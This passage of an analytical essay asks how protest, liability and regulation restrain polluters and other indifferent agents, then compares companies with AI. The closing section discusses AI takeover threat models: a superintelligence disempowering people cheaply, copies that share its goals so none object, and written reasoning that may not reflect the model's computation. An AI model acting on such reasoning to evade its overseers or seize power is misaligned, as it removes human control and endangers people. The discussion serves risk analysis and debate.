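The general claim could mean that most harm is a by-product or, more loosely, that most harm does not require hatred. The looser version is much better supported. Slavery, conquest for land, the murder of protesters and the farming of animals all use harm as a means, but an agent that gave no weight to its victims' welfare would do any of them if it benefited. The Holocaust is different because the killers kept going when it did not benefit them.

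The stricter version is probably true of deaths today, though by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. It is false of forced labour, and nobody has enough evidence to settle it for past centuries. It is least reliable when the weak have land or labour that the strong want, or can still obstruct them. In those cases, most of the deaths often occur at the stage when the strong seize what they want and put down resistance. Greenblatt's guesses about AI are consistent with such a stage, since he expects a takeover itself to kill nearly as many people as the industrial expansion after it.

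## Voice: votes, protest, complaints and disclosure

People who oppose mines are sometimes prosecuted or killed, which suggests that opposition can work. But a protest that keeps a mine out of one valley may only move it to another, where people complain less.

Voice can change what an indifferent company does, without making it care about anyone, by raising the penalty it expects. Angry neighbours make a site more expensive because protests and hearings delay it. Complaints can alert a regulator to a breach he had missed, which makes a fine more likely. The official who issues the permits can lose his job through votes or bad publicity, which gives him a reason to enforce rules he used to ignore.

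A company can respond by cleaning up or by going elsewhere, depending largely on whether it has already built. Moving a working factory is expensive, so its owner will usually find it cheaper to run the filters. A company still choosing a site may be able to pick another town at little cost. We should therefore expect voice to reduce the harm from existing plants, but often only to move the harm from planned ones to other towns.

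### Complaints about polluters in China

The best evidence on existing plants comes from a nationwide experiment in China, where citizens cannot vote out the officials who regulate industry. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) covers 24,620 plants that produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Automatic monitors measure each plant's emissions, and the government publishes the readings hourly. Local regulators can therefore see which plants exceed the limits, yet more than a third did so in 2019.

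The researchers randomly divided the plants into three groups. When a plant in the private group broke a limit, a volunteer complained to the local environmental bureau by hotline, website or direct message, or phoned the company. When a plant in the public group broke one, a volunteer posted essentially the same complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. The researchers left the control group alone. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints between May and December 2020.

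On an average day, 0.94 per cent of the control plants broke a limit. Private complaints lowered that rate by about 24 per cent and public ones by about 62 per cent. Public complaints also reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' smoke by 12.2 per cent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from plants that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment.

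Regulators already knew what the complaints said about emissions, so the complaints must have influenced them in another way. Regulators had told the researchers that local politicians wanted them to go easy on important companies, but that a protest could end their careers. They could take a public complaint as a sign that a breach might lead to a protest. To test this explanation, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts. Regulators were then 40 per cent more likely to reply and about 65 per cent more likely to show that they had inspected the plant. Threatening to take a private complaint to a higher level of government made no significant difference.

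Buntaine and colleagues tested whether regulators dealt with these complaints by neglecting other plants. They exposed 95 per cent of the plants to possible complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. The control plants did not break the limits more often in the cities with more complaints, as they should have if regulators had only shifted their attention. Independent monitors also recorded about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide in the air of those cities. The air result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the estimates for the control plants are imprecise. The complaints therefore probably did not just move pollution from some plants to others, but they may have moved a little of it.

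Complying was also unusually cheap, because almost all the large plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already had the necessary equipment and sometimes switched it off to save energy. A social media post might not have persuaded DuPont to build an incinerator. The researchers calculate that publicly reporting every breach would prevent 51,000 breaches a year if plants kept responding in the same way. But regulators might stop worrying about such posts once they learned that few led to protests.

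### Newspapers and published emissions

The Chinese readings were public before the experiment began, but they had much more effect once somebody used them to complain. The United States has published similar information since the late 1980s in the Toxics Release Inventory, which lists the toxic chemicals that each large industrial plant releases. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. These companies may simply have had the most room to improve.

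Falling figures in the inventory can also be misleading, because companies report their own data and can leave out a chemical if they use less than a certain amount. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could come from plants that had dropped below this threshold. Such a plant may still be releasing the chemical, but its releases no longer appear in the inventory.

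Few people look up their local factory's emissions in a government database, so whether anybody notices them may depend on newspaper coverage. The economist Pamela Campa tested this with data on about 16,000 plants from 1998 to 2009. In her theory, people who read about a plant's emissions buy less of what it makes, so a plant with more newspapers nearby has more reason to use clean technology. According to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*, she also searched a newspaper archive for stories about the 20 largest polluters in each state and concluded that coverage pushes companies to clean up.

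Customers may matter less than this theory suggests. In China, complaints did not consistently have a larger effect on companies that make finished goods, even though these companies have more reason to worry about their public image. It is also hard to separate the effect of a news story from the reasons for writing it, since regulators may already be pressing a plant that is notorious enough to attract reporters.

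Newspaper closures are a better test, because papers usually close for reasons that have little to do with nearby factories. Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness?*, compared plants in counties that lost a local newspaper with plants that the same companies owned elsewhere. Toxic emissions rose by 10 per cent in the counties that lost a paper. The plants released more toxic chemicals per unit of output but did not produce more, so the rise did not come from companies moving production to those counties.

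The increase was larger in places that already had few newspapers, and the spread of online media did not prevent it. It was also larger where residents were more concerned about the environment. Their concern seems to have restrained companies mainly when a newspaper could report what the local plant was doing.

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, found a similar pattern across many kinds of corporate misconduct. After a local paper closed, violations at local facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. These figures cover only what the authorities caught, so if newspapers also help them to catch offenders, the true increase was larger.

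### Coal miners and forest villages

Workers have more power over a company than its neighbours do, because the company needs them. But a miner who reports a dangerous roof on his own risks his job. A union can complain on behalf of all the miners and defend those who speak up. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Unionisation was associated with 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths.

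Union mines reported more injuries overall, but Morantz attributes this to differences in how union and non-union mines report injuries. A mine can leave a sprained back out of its records more easily than a death or an amputation, so she relied on the most serious accidents. Her evidence is still weaker than an experiment, because union mines may differ from others in ways she could not measure. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions. A company might also move production from a union mine to a non-union one, and some of the danger would move with it.

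Political representation can protect people who have less to bargain with. India's Scheduled Tribes number about 100 million, and many of them live in or near forests. A 1996 law covering areas where they are concentrated gave them at least half the seats on local councils and every council chair. In *Representation and Forest Conservation* (2024), Saad Gulzar, Apoorva Lal and Benjamin Pasquale compared how forests changed in places that held elections under this law with how they changed in places that had not yet done so. Tree cover increased and deforestation slowed after the elections.

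Although the law was not mainly about forests, Gulzar and colleagues suggest that the new councils protected the trees because their members lived off the forest and stood to lose it to mining and other commercial projects. If mining companies responded by moving to districts without such councils, the comparison would overstate the law's effect. But some deposits have no close substitute elsewhere, so a council that refuses a mine may prevent the damage altogether.

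### When protest moves the harm

Hazardous waste is much easier to move than a mineral deposit. Hamilton (1993), in *Politics and Social Costs*, found that waste companies deciding where to expand considered how likely residents were to organise against them. He measured this by voter turnout (Boyce, Klemer and colleagues 1999). His later study of postal districts found much the same. People who vote in large numbers can thus keep waste away without protesting, because companies expect opposition and avoid them.

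Choosing sites where residents are less likely to object does not reduce the amount of waste, and it may increase the harm. A company might avoid a thinly populated suburb where many lawyers live and expand in a crowded district whose residents rarely vote.

Comparing whole states should show whether voice reduces pollution overall, because moving harm between towns does not change a state's total. Boyce's group ranked the 50 American states by how evenly power was distributed, using voter turnout, tax fairness, access to public health insurance and education levels. States where power was more evenly distributed had stronger environmental policies, and states with stronger policies had less environmental damage. This suggests voice does more than move harm around, but the states differ in many other ways, and a state can also export its waste.

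Protest can leave hazardous waste without a disposal site. Resources' *Protest Property Rights and Hazardous Waste* argues that residents had in effect gained the right to block new facilities, which was good for them but imposed large costs on everyone else. Factories went on producing waste and kept more and more of it in temporary storage, often in worse conditions than a new facility would have provided. In *EcoPopulism* (1994), the sociologist Andrew Szasz argued more hopefully that blocking dumps made disposal more expensive, which gave companies a reason to produce less waste. Both effects are plausible, but the reduction in waste probably takes longer because companies have to redesign their processes.

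The Resources article proposes letting a company request a referendum and offer the community a package of benefits for a yes vote. Residents could then refuse the waste by voting no. A poor town might accept less than a rich one, so the waste could still end up among poor people, but they would at least have agreed to it and received something in return.

A vote can also shift harm onto a few households within a town. A town of 100 households might vote on a waste plant that would bring each household 100 dollars but cost the ten next to it 2,000 dollars each. The proposal would pass by 90 votes to 10, although the town would gain 10,000 dollars and lose 20,000. *Siting noxious facilities* (Hamilton and Eynan, 2023) shows that majority votes can leave a whole locality worse off, depending on how severe the harm is and where people live. It proposes using these two factors to calculate how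 large a majority a town should require. In the example, the required majority would have to be more than 90 per cent.

### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, Americans used their votes on an unusual scale to oppose the data centres that run AI systems. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states on 3 November (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Counts differ slightly, but not about the outcome. The election website Ballotpedia found that voters had chosen tighter controls in 46 of the 47 measures decided since the start of the year (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). The industry's only victory in November was in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures (Mahoney,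 *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

Voters also replaced officials. Georgia elects the five members of the commission that regulates its electricity companies, and Republicans had controlled it for decades. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how anger over data centres' effect on electricity bills became a major issue in the 2025 elections, when Democrats won two of the seats. In November 2026 they won a third seat and took control. Many issues affect elections, but regulators elsewhere now have reason to think they could lose their jobs for approving data centres.

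Control of a state commission may protect people from higher bills better than a town's ban on data centres can. If a data centre moves to the next county and buys power from the same company, the town's residents escape the noise but may still pay for new power stations and lines. A commission that sets prices for the whole state can make the data centre pay for them wherever in the state it builds.

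Local bans had delayed little construction by the time of the vote. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Places with temporary bans had about 21 gigawatts of data centres planned, but the firm expected the bans to delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. Most bans did not cover the project's site, came after the company had its permit, or would end too soon to delay construction. The firm left out a statewide pause in Texas, which could affect far more.

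Some projects have already moved. The company Townsite Solar 2 asked Boulder City, Nevada, for permission to build a data centre on city-owned land, then withdrew its request and turned to nearby federal land (Sheehan, 2026, *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land*). The city's planning commission had voted 6 to 1 against the project in May, and the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the other site in June (Kump, 2026, *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*). The people of Boulder City may therefore get much the same data centre on land where their local officials cannot refuse it. The new site might not be final, because in December the project was facing legal and environmental scrutiny after a ruling by an appeals board (KSBY, 2026, *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*).

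State governments can also take away a town's right to refuse. Kump describes a 2025 law in West Virginia that exempts certain large data centres from county and municipal rules on matters such as zoning and noise. He argues that projects are heading to such states, federal land and counties too poor to turn the money down. An industry spokesman likewise warned that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off", but he had an interest in making the bans look futile.

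Figures on rural areas are consistent with displacement but do not prove it. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that companies plan to build two thirds of new data centres in rural communities, but only a quarter of nearly 700 local restrictions are there. Many rural places have lost their newspapers, and developers often reveal little about their plans, so residents may find out too late to organise. But new data centres need far more land and power than old ones, which would draw them to the countryside even if nobody in the cities objected. Cities have also had data centres for longer, so they have had more time to restrict them.

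It is too early to know how many of the rejected projects will move, shrink or disappear. To find out, researchers would have to follow each one from the first application to whatever the company eventually builds, and compare the people around the old and new sites. They would also have to record the terms, because a project that moves but has to use quieter generators and pay for its own power lines does less harm than the original would have.

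### Who has to listen

Voice works only when the decision-maker needs something from the people speaking or from someone who listens to them. Chinese regulators need to avoid protests even though they do not need votes, and a mine owner needs miners. But the federal officials who approved the site near Boulder City needed nothing from the city's planning commission.

The residents of Flint, Michigan, had elections, a free press and good reason to complain, but they had not elected the person who decided where their water came from. The city was in financial trouble, and the governor had put an emergency manager in charge of it. In March 2015 the elected council voted 7 to 1 to return to the old water supply, but the manager refused. The governor backed the return that October, two weeks after a local paediatrician called a press conference about the lead in children's blood.

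## Liability: making the agent pay

In 2020, six years after Flint changed its water supply, the state of Michigan agreed to pay residents $600 million, most of it for people who had been children at the time. Taxpayers funded the settlement, so it cost the officials who had made the decisions very little. Damages matter more to a company because they reduce the profit it exists to make.

Liability works well against a polluting company that is indifferent to its neighbours, because the company will fit a filter if it expects to lose more money without one. The neighbours can use liability without winning an election or embarrassing a regulator, though they need a court that will hear them and a company that can pay.

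### When the threat of paying is enough

An indifferent company will pay to prevent a harm only if

chance of paying × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller) ÷ (1 + r)^t > cost of prevention

where t is the number of years until it has to pay and r is its yearly discount rate, the return it could earn on the money in the meantime. The left side is the expected penalty from the siting formula, adjusted for delay and for the fact that a court cannot collect more than the company owns.

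Suppose a company does harm worth 100, has a 30 per cent chance of ever paying for it, and would pay in 20 years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a bill of 100 in 20 years is worth about 21.5 today, and 30 per cent of that is about 6.4. The company will therefore not spend 10 on prevention, even though that would avoid harm worth 100.

| Situation | Expected penalty today | Does the company spend 10 on prevention? |
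|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100, 30% chance of paying, due in 20 years | 6.4 | No |
| The same, but due in 10 years | 13.9 | Yes |
| The same as the first, but a 60% chance of paying | 12.9 | Yes |
| The same as the first, but the company owns only 40 | 2.6 | No |

Courts could correct for the delay by adding interest at 8 per cent, which would raise the bill to 466, and for the low chance of paying by dividing that bill by 0.3. The company would then owe about 1,550, more than 15 times the harm, and the threat would work in full only if the company owned that much.

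Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) summarises a model by the economist Steven Shavell in which a firm chooses how much to spend on care. Suppose an accident would do harm worth 100, and its chance is 20 per cent if the firm spends nothing, 10 per cent if it spends 5, and 8 per cent if it spends 9. Spending plus expected damages comes to 20, 15 and 17, so a firm that would have to pay in full spends 5. That is also the best choice for society, because the firm bears the whole cost. A firm that can lose only 30 in damages faces totals of 6, 8 and 11.4, so it spends nothing.

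Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if a court finds that it took too little care. An indifferent company will usually take the care that courts require and no more, even if it knows of a cheap extra precaution that courts don't know about. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to take that precaution.

### Firms with too little to lose

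Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Pesticide dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic outside. As Alberini and Austin recount, the EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32. A federal judge fined Allied $13.2 million in 1976 because it had also discharged Kepone into the James River.

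A parent company can get similar protection by putting a dirty plant into a subsidiary. The Superfund law of 1980 lets the EPA make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, but American courts disagreed about whether a parent should pay when its subsidiary went bankrupt. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or could have done so. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, ruling that a parent's normal oversight of a subsidiary does not make it liable.

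The ruling created a natural experiment because it changed the law for about half the country's plants but changed little for the rest. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. They measured waste released into the ground, because Superfund mainly covers that, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

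The plants did not detectably increase production or employment. They made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution, and the increase in emissions was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts. Investors seem to have understood that the ruling would benefit parent companies, as shares in those with the most to gain rose by about 1 per cent more than expected around the time of the Court's hearing.

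We would expect this of indifferent parent companies, since the only thing that had changed about the neighbours was who might have to pay for harming them. The effect may look small because the ruling spared parent companies only the costs that a bankrupt subsidiary could not pay. Subsidiaries were still liable, and separate regulations still governed how working plants disposed of waste. The result is therefore little evidence of how much companies would pollute with no liability at all.

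### Moving the risk to smaller firms, and back

Alberini and Austin studied accidental chemical releases between 1987 and 1995, when the number of states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. In their initial estimates, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries from spills as otherwise similar states, and about 40 per cent more after they allowed for lasting differences between states.

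But states that had already suffered many serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin accounted for this, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with fewer injuries. In states that had adopted it, injuries fell by about 10 per cent over five years. The correction may be imperfect, because it uses past spills to predict which states changed their laws, and past spills may also directly help predict later ones.

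The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), also concludes that strict liability makes releases less frequent and less severe, but finds that smaller firms are associated with more releases in states with strict liability. One explanation is that larger companies hand their riskiest work to firms with little to lose, as Allied did. Ringleb and Wiggins had found in 1990 that small firms moved into the most hazardous industries after companies became liable for diseases that workers developed years later. The pattern does not hold for every substance. An earlier paper by Alberini and Austin, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, found that small firms had a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine under strict liability, but that the law made no difference to the number of spills of chlorinated and similar solvents.

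Governments can reduce this problem by requiring companies to show in advance that somebody will pay. A 2001 Texas law made oil and gas producers buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, usually a bond, which guarantees that the insurer will pay if the producer does not. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on each producer's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs. A careless producer therefore paid for its risk while it was still in business.

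Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, estimated the effects of the insurance requirement by using the fact that producers became subject to it at different times, as they renewed their licences. Among small firms, the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes and reduced production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive drilling stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that this drilling may have been doing more harm than good. Strict liability alone may push risky work towards firms that cannot pay for the damage, but compulsory insurance seems to have moved it away from them.

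Insurance does not solve the other problems in the deterrence condition. If the company in the example owned 40 and had to insure for the full 100, a fair premium would be 6.4, compared with the 2.6 it would expect to lose without insurance. The company still would not spend 10 on prevention, because the insurer also discounts distant claims and expects most victims never to collect.

A bond protects the public only up to its value, and American states have often set that value too low. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reports that plugging and cleaning up oil and gas wells would cost $151.3 billion if companies left the job to the government. The money available falls short, so taxpayers may have to cover the rest. Suing a company achieves little once it is bankrupt. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet said in an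 interview quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026).

### Deaths at work

Liability is more likely to work when the victim is easy to identify and the agent has to pay soon after the harm, as with many accidents at work. Most American states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. It pays injured workers, or the families of those killed, without requiring them to prove that the employer was at fault. In return, workers usually give up the right to sue the employer. Each payment may be smaller than a successful lawsuit would bring, but workers are much more likely to get it, and they get it sooner.

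Insurers charge many employers, especially large ones, more for workers' compensation coverage if they have worse accident records. In *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi used differences in benefits between states to estimate that without workers' compensation, the rate of deaths at work might be as much as a third higher. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways, but the size of the estimate suggests that employers respond strongly to a cost they cannot easily avoid.

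Price Fishback (1987) found the opposite in early twentieth-century coal mines, where death rates rose after states made it easier for miners to collect compensation. Miners often worked far apart in underground rooms, so supervising them closely could cost a company more than compensating the families of those who died. Employers paid miners by the ton, so they earned nothing for time spent propping up the roof, and compensation may have made them slightly more willing to risk leaving it unpropped. Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and in those mines that was often the miner.

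Workers' compensation is also much less effective against slow diseases, because their cause is harder to prove than that of an injury such as a fall from a scaffold. A worker who develops lung cancer at 65 may have smoked and worked for six employers, and the company responsible may have closed by then.

### Victims who cannot make anyone pay

People outside the factory have the same difficulty proving what made them ill, and usually have no insurance scheme to help them. Like DuPont's neighbours, they may not know they have been exposed.

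Even when everyone knows about the pollution, its harm to each person may be too small to prove. American courts usually require plaintiffs to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their illness. Suppose a disease would kill 1,000 people in a region anyway, and smoke from a plant causes another 200 deaths from the same disease. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the chance that the plant caused any particular death is one in six. Every family loses in court, and the company pays nothing for the 200 deaths. If the smoke had killed 1,100 people instead, the chance would be just over half. All 2,100 families could win, and the company would pay for almost twice as many deaths as it had caused.

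Most deaths from fine particles are hard to trace to a particular polluter, because heart disease and lung disease have many causes and the particles come from many chimneys. The cost of suing can also leave harm uncompensated. If a factory does 50 dollars' worth of damage to each of a million homes, the total is 50 million dollars, but no owner will hire a lawyer over 50 dollars. Class actions, in which one case covers many victims, can help with small losses like these, but they help less when each victim has to prove a separate illness.

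A right to damages protects the powerless only if they hold it themselves. Some victims, including animals, have no right to sue. People not yet born cannot sue either, and the company may have closed before they are old enough to notice the harm. In the American South under slavery, a slaveholder could sometimes recover damages from a company whose carelessness had killed an enslaved worker he had hired out to it, because the law treated the worker as his property and the death as his loss.

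### Harm without intent in civil-rights law

Indifferent agents are especially hard for discrimination laws to deal with, because they can hurt one race far more than another without intending to. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and it followed that ruling in *Feeney*, the case about veterans' jobs.

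Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including those of many state agencies that issue pollution permits. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also banned policies that had a discriminatory "effect", a standard lawyers call disparate impact. Some of these regulations applied the standard to the choice of sites for facilities.

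The test forbade only some unequal results. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, complainants generally had to show with extensive statistics that a particular policy had significantly harmed the protected group. If the policy had a legitimate aim, they also had to show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve it. Comparing alternatives in this way resembles the choice between sites B and C, where the company could spare its neighbours most of the harm for very little money. The test works against an indifferent agent because nobody has to prove what the agent wanted.

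In practice, the threat was weak. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce these regulations, so they had to rely on federal agencies. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2016 that the EPA had never made a formal finding of discrimination. *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that during the Biden administration, the EPA found that Black residents of "Cancer Alley", an industrial stretch of Louisiana, faced high health risks, but closed its investigation after opposition from Republican officials.

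Louisiana had also sued the government. In August 2024 a federal judge called the disparate-impact regulations illegal everywhere in the United States but limited his order to Louisiana (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Quashes EPA Civil Rights Regulations for Louisiana*, 2024). The order stopped the EPA and the Justice Department from enforcing the requirements against any entity in the state (U.S. District Court, 2024). The state then asked the judge to strike down the regulations themselves, and that request was still pending in early 2025 (EPA, 2025). In September 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a judge had struck them down.

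By then the federal government was removing the standard itself. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, including the two references to "effect" in its rule on where recipients of federal money put facilities. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists similar repeals by the departments of the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture. The Education Department dropped its rule in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)), and the health department issued a final rule eliminating its disparate-impact standard the same year (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)). In August, the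 EPA sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of its own nondiscrimination regulations.

Some claims about unequal effects survive these repeals. Congress wrote the standard into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court upheld it for housing in 2015, so agencies can weaken their guidance there but cannot remove the right to sue. Under Title VI, the Department of Justice will still prosecute intentional discrimination. Unequal results can also still be evidence of intent, although they will seldom prove it when the agent was merely indifferent.

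The Justice Department argued that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination, so its old regulations banned conduct that Congress had allowed. It also argued that the standard pushed organisations to consider race in order to even out results, which may itself be illegal. Another objection was that an organisation might not know about an unequal effect without paying for an investigation. Defenders of the standard could call that its main benefit, because an indifferent agency would otherwise have no reason to find out who lives downwind.

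### Regulation before the harm

Direct regulation avoids several of these problems because it applies before anyone gets hurt. An inspector who finds a missing filter can fine the company without showing that the smoke made a particular person ill, and the company pays within months.

In the worked example, suppose a regulator requires the filter, has a 30 per cent chance each year of catching a company without one, and sets the fine at 5. Over 20 years, the company expects to pay 30 in fines, the same as its expected damages if we ignore the delay. But the fines start in the first year, so discounted at 8 per cent a year they are worth about 14.7 today, against 6.4 for the damages, and the company fits the filter. The threat also works on a company with far less money, since no single fine exceeds 5.

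Regulation seems to have produced much of the fall in American industrial pollution. In *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), the economists Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that air pollution from manufacturing fell by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008, even though factories produced considerably more, mostly because they made the same kinds of goods with less pollution. Shapiro and Walker used a model of the economy to estimate the price on pollution that would explain the change, and found that it had roughly doubled. They attributed most of the fall to stricter environmental regulation rather than to trade or productivity.

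Their method could not cleanly separate regulation from everything else that makes pollution expensive. The implied price also reflects fear of lawsuits and angry neighbours, so liability may deserve some of the credit. But the pollutants they studied, such as sulphur dioxide and fine particles, cause thinly spread harm, which courts handle badly, and the government tightened its rules on them during those years.

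Regulators must know which substances are dangerous before they can write a rule. Companies often find out first, and a company that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to act on what it knows, even if no rule mentions the substance. This is one argument for using both liability and regulation. Akey and Appel cite research showing that each covers some of the other's weaknesses, because regulators have imperfect information and bankruptcy undermines lawsuits.

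Regulation also depends on a government willing to enforce it. In the first half of 2026 the federal government loosened limits on industrial chemicals such as ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment and can cause cancer (Law360, *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026*, 2026). *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the agency's wider retreat from protecting air and water. Critics fear this retreat will have lasting effects on public health. A company that expects fewer inspections has less reason to run its filters, even if the written limits stay the same.

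Courts can still act when regulators do not. In 2022 an Illinois jury awarded $363 million to Sue Kamuda, who had developed breast cancer after living near a Sterigenics plant that released ethylene oxide. The plant had begun using the gas more than three decades before the verdict. Sterigenics won the next trial, then agreed to pay $408 million to settle more than 870 other claims.

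## What carries over from firms to AI

If Sterigenics had refused to pay, a court could have seized its property, and the company's own managers and bankers would have obeyed the court. Whether anything similar could restrain a superintelligence depends on how much AI resembles a company, and people who compare the two draw opposite conclusions.

### Two readings of the comparison

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that the AI people fear is really modeled on corporations. He thought technology billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing to reach its goal because they run their own companies that way. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as writing that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* quotes a passage in which he found it ironic that people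 hoped to make AI friendly when society had never taught companies ethics.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that the likeness between firms and AI is real but does not make AI safe. Everyone at Facebook knows that people value time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligence might likewise understand what people value and ignore it. Alexander compared Chiang's reasoning to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power station because stars already run on fusion. Some readers objected that Chiang was warning about capitalism, not arguing that AI was harmless. If they are right, the two writers disagree mainly about which danger deserves more attention.

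On one reading, companies already show the danger in a weak form. In an NZ Herald article, Stuart Russell described the fossil fuel industry as a machine with human components and a fixed goal, profit, that had "outwitted the rest of the human race". But companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*. They come closest to what Bostrom called collective superintelligence, a term he reserved for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

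Grace turned the comparison into an objection by rewriting the standard argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, they seek power, and they can do things no individual can, so by the same reasoning they should soon take the future away from us. They cause real problems, but few people think those problems will end humanity. Perhaps corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. In that case, Grace says, the argument about AI has to include these differences.

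*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she chose the wrong comparison, because the greatest risks come from the most powerful agents, and the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have done worse things than companies, including the Great Leap Forward and the Holocaust. A powerful government is also more like a superintelligence than a company is, because no higher court can enforce a judgment against it. But a government still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, while a superintelligence might not, and that difference could matter a great deal.

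### What holds companies back

| What restrains a company | Does it restrain today's AI agents? | Would it restrain a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff can refuse orders or leak documents | Partly, because people run the computers and can read the logs | Only while it depended on people, or on other AIs that might report it |
| It needs workers and customers | Yes, through the company that sells the agent | Not if machines could do the work |
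| It owns property that a court can take | The developer does, but the agent owns nothing | Only if a court could take it |
| The state is stronger | Yes | No, by assumption |

Staff restrain a company less than one might hope. DuPont's doctors and lawyers wanted the company to stop using PFOA and lost the argument, but their emails and memos later helped make it pay. A superintelligence could give every task to copies of itself that shared its goals, so none of them would have a reason to object. Its developers might still read its written reasoning, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) notes that it is uncertain how accurately such reasoning represents the model's computation.

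Limited assets stop a company from building everywhere at once, but they also make it judgment-proof, meaning that a court cannot make it pay more than it owns. Today's AI agents are an extreme case because they own nothing a court could take. A superintelligence might control enormous wealth, but it would have no reason to fear a court too weak to seize that wealth.

The strength of the state matters most, because the other restraints partly depend on it. A whistleblower needs protection from the company, and customers need courts to enforce their contracts. A company that tried to overthrow a government would risk everything it had for a small chance of success. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a far superior AI could disempower people with little effort and would gain a great deal by doing so. They were answering the philosopher Nathan Sharadin, who doubts that extreme power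 would usually serve an agent's goals better than a moderate amount.

One might also object that an AI would have more direct ways to achieve most goals than seizing power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it could do both, just as people exercise to stay healthy even though they need water more urgently. This holds only if the AI could seize power with very little effort or risk, which depends on how much stronger the AI is than people.

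They also warn that whoever controlled an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could use it to dominate everyone else. A company or government with such systems in every post would have no staff left to refuse an order, so AI could remove that restraint on existing institutions long before any machine acted for itself.

### If institutions stop needing people

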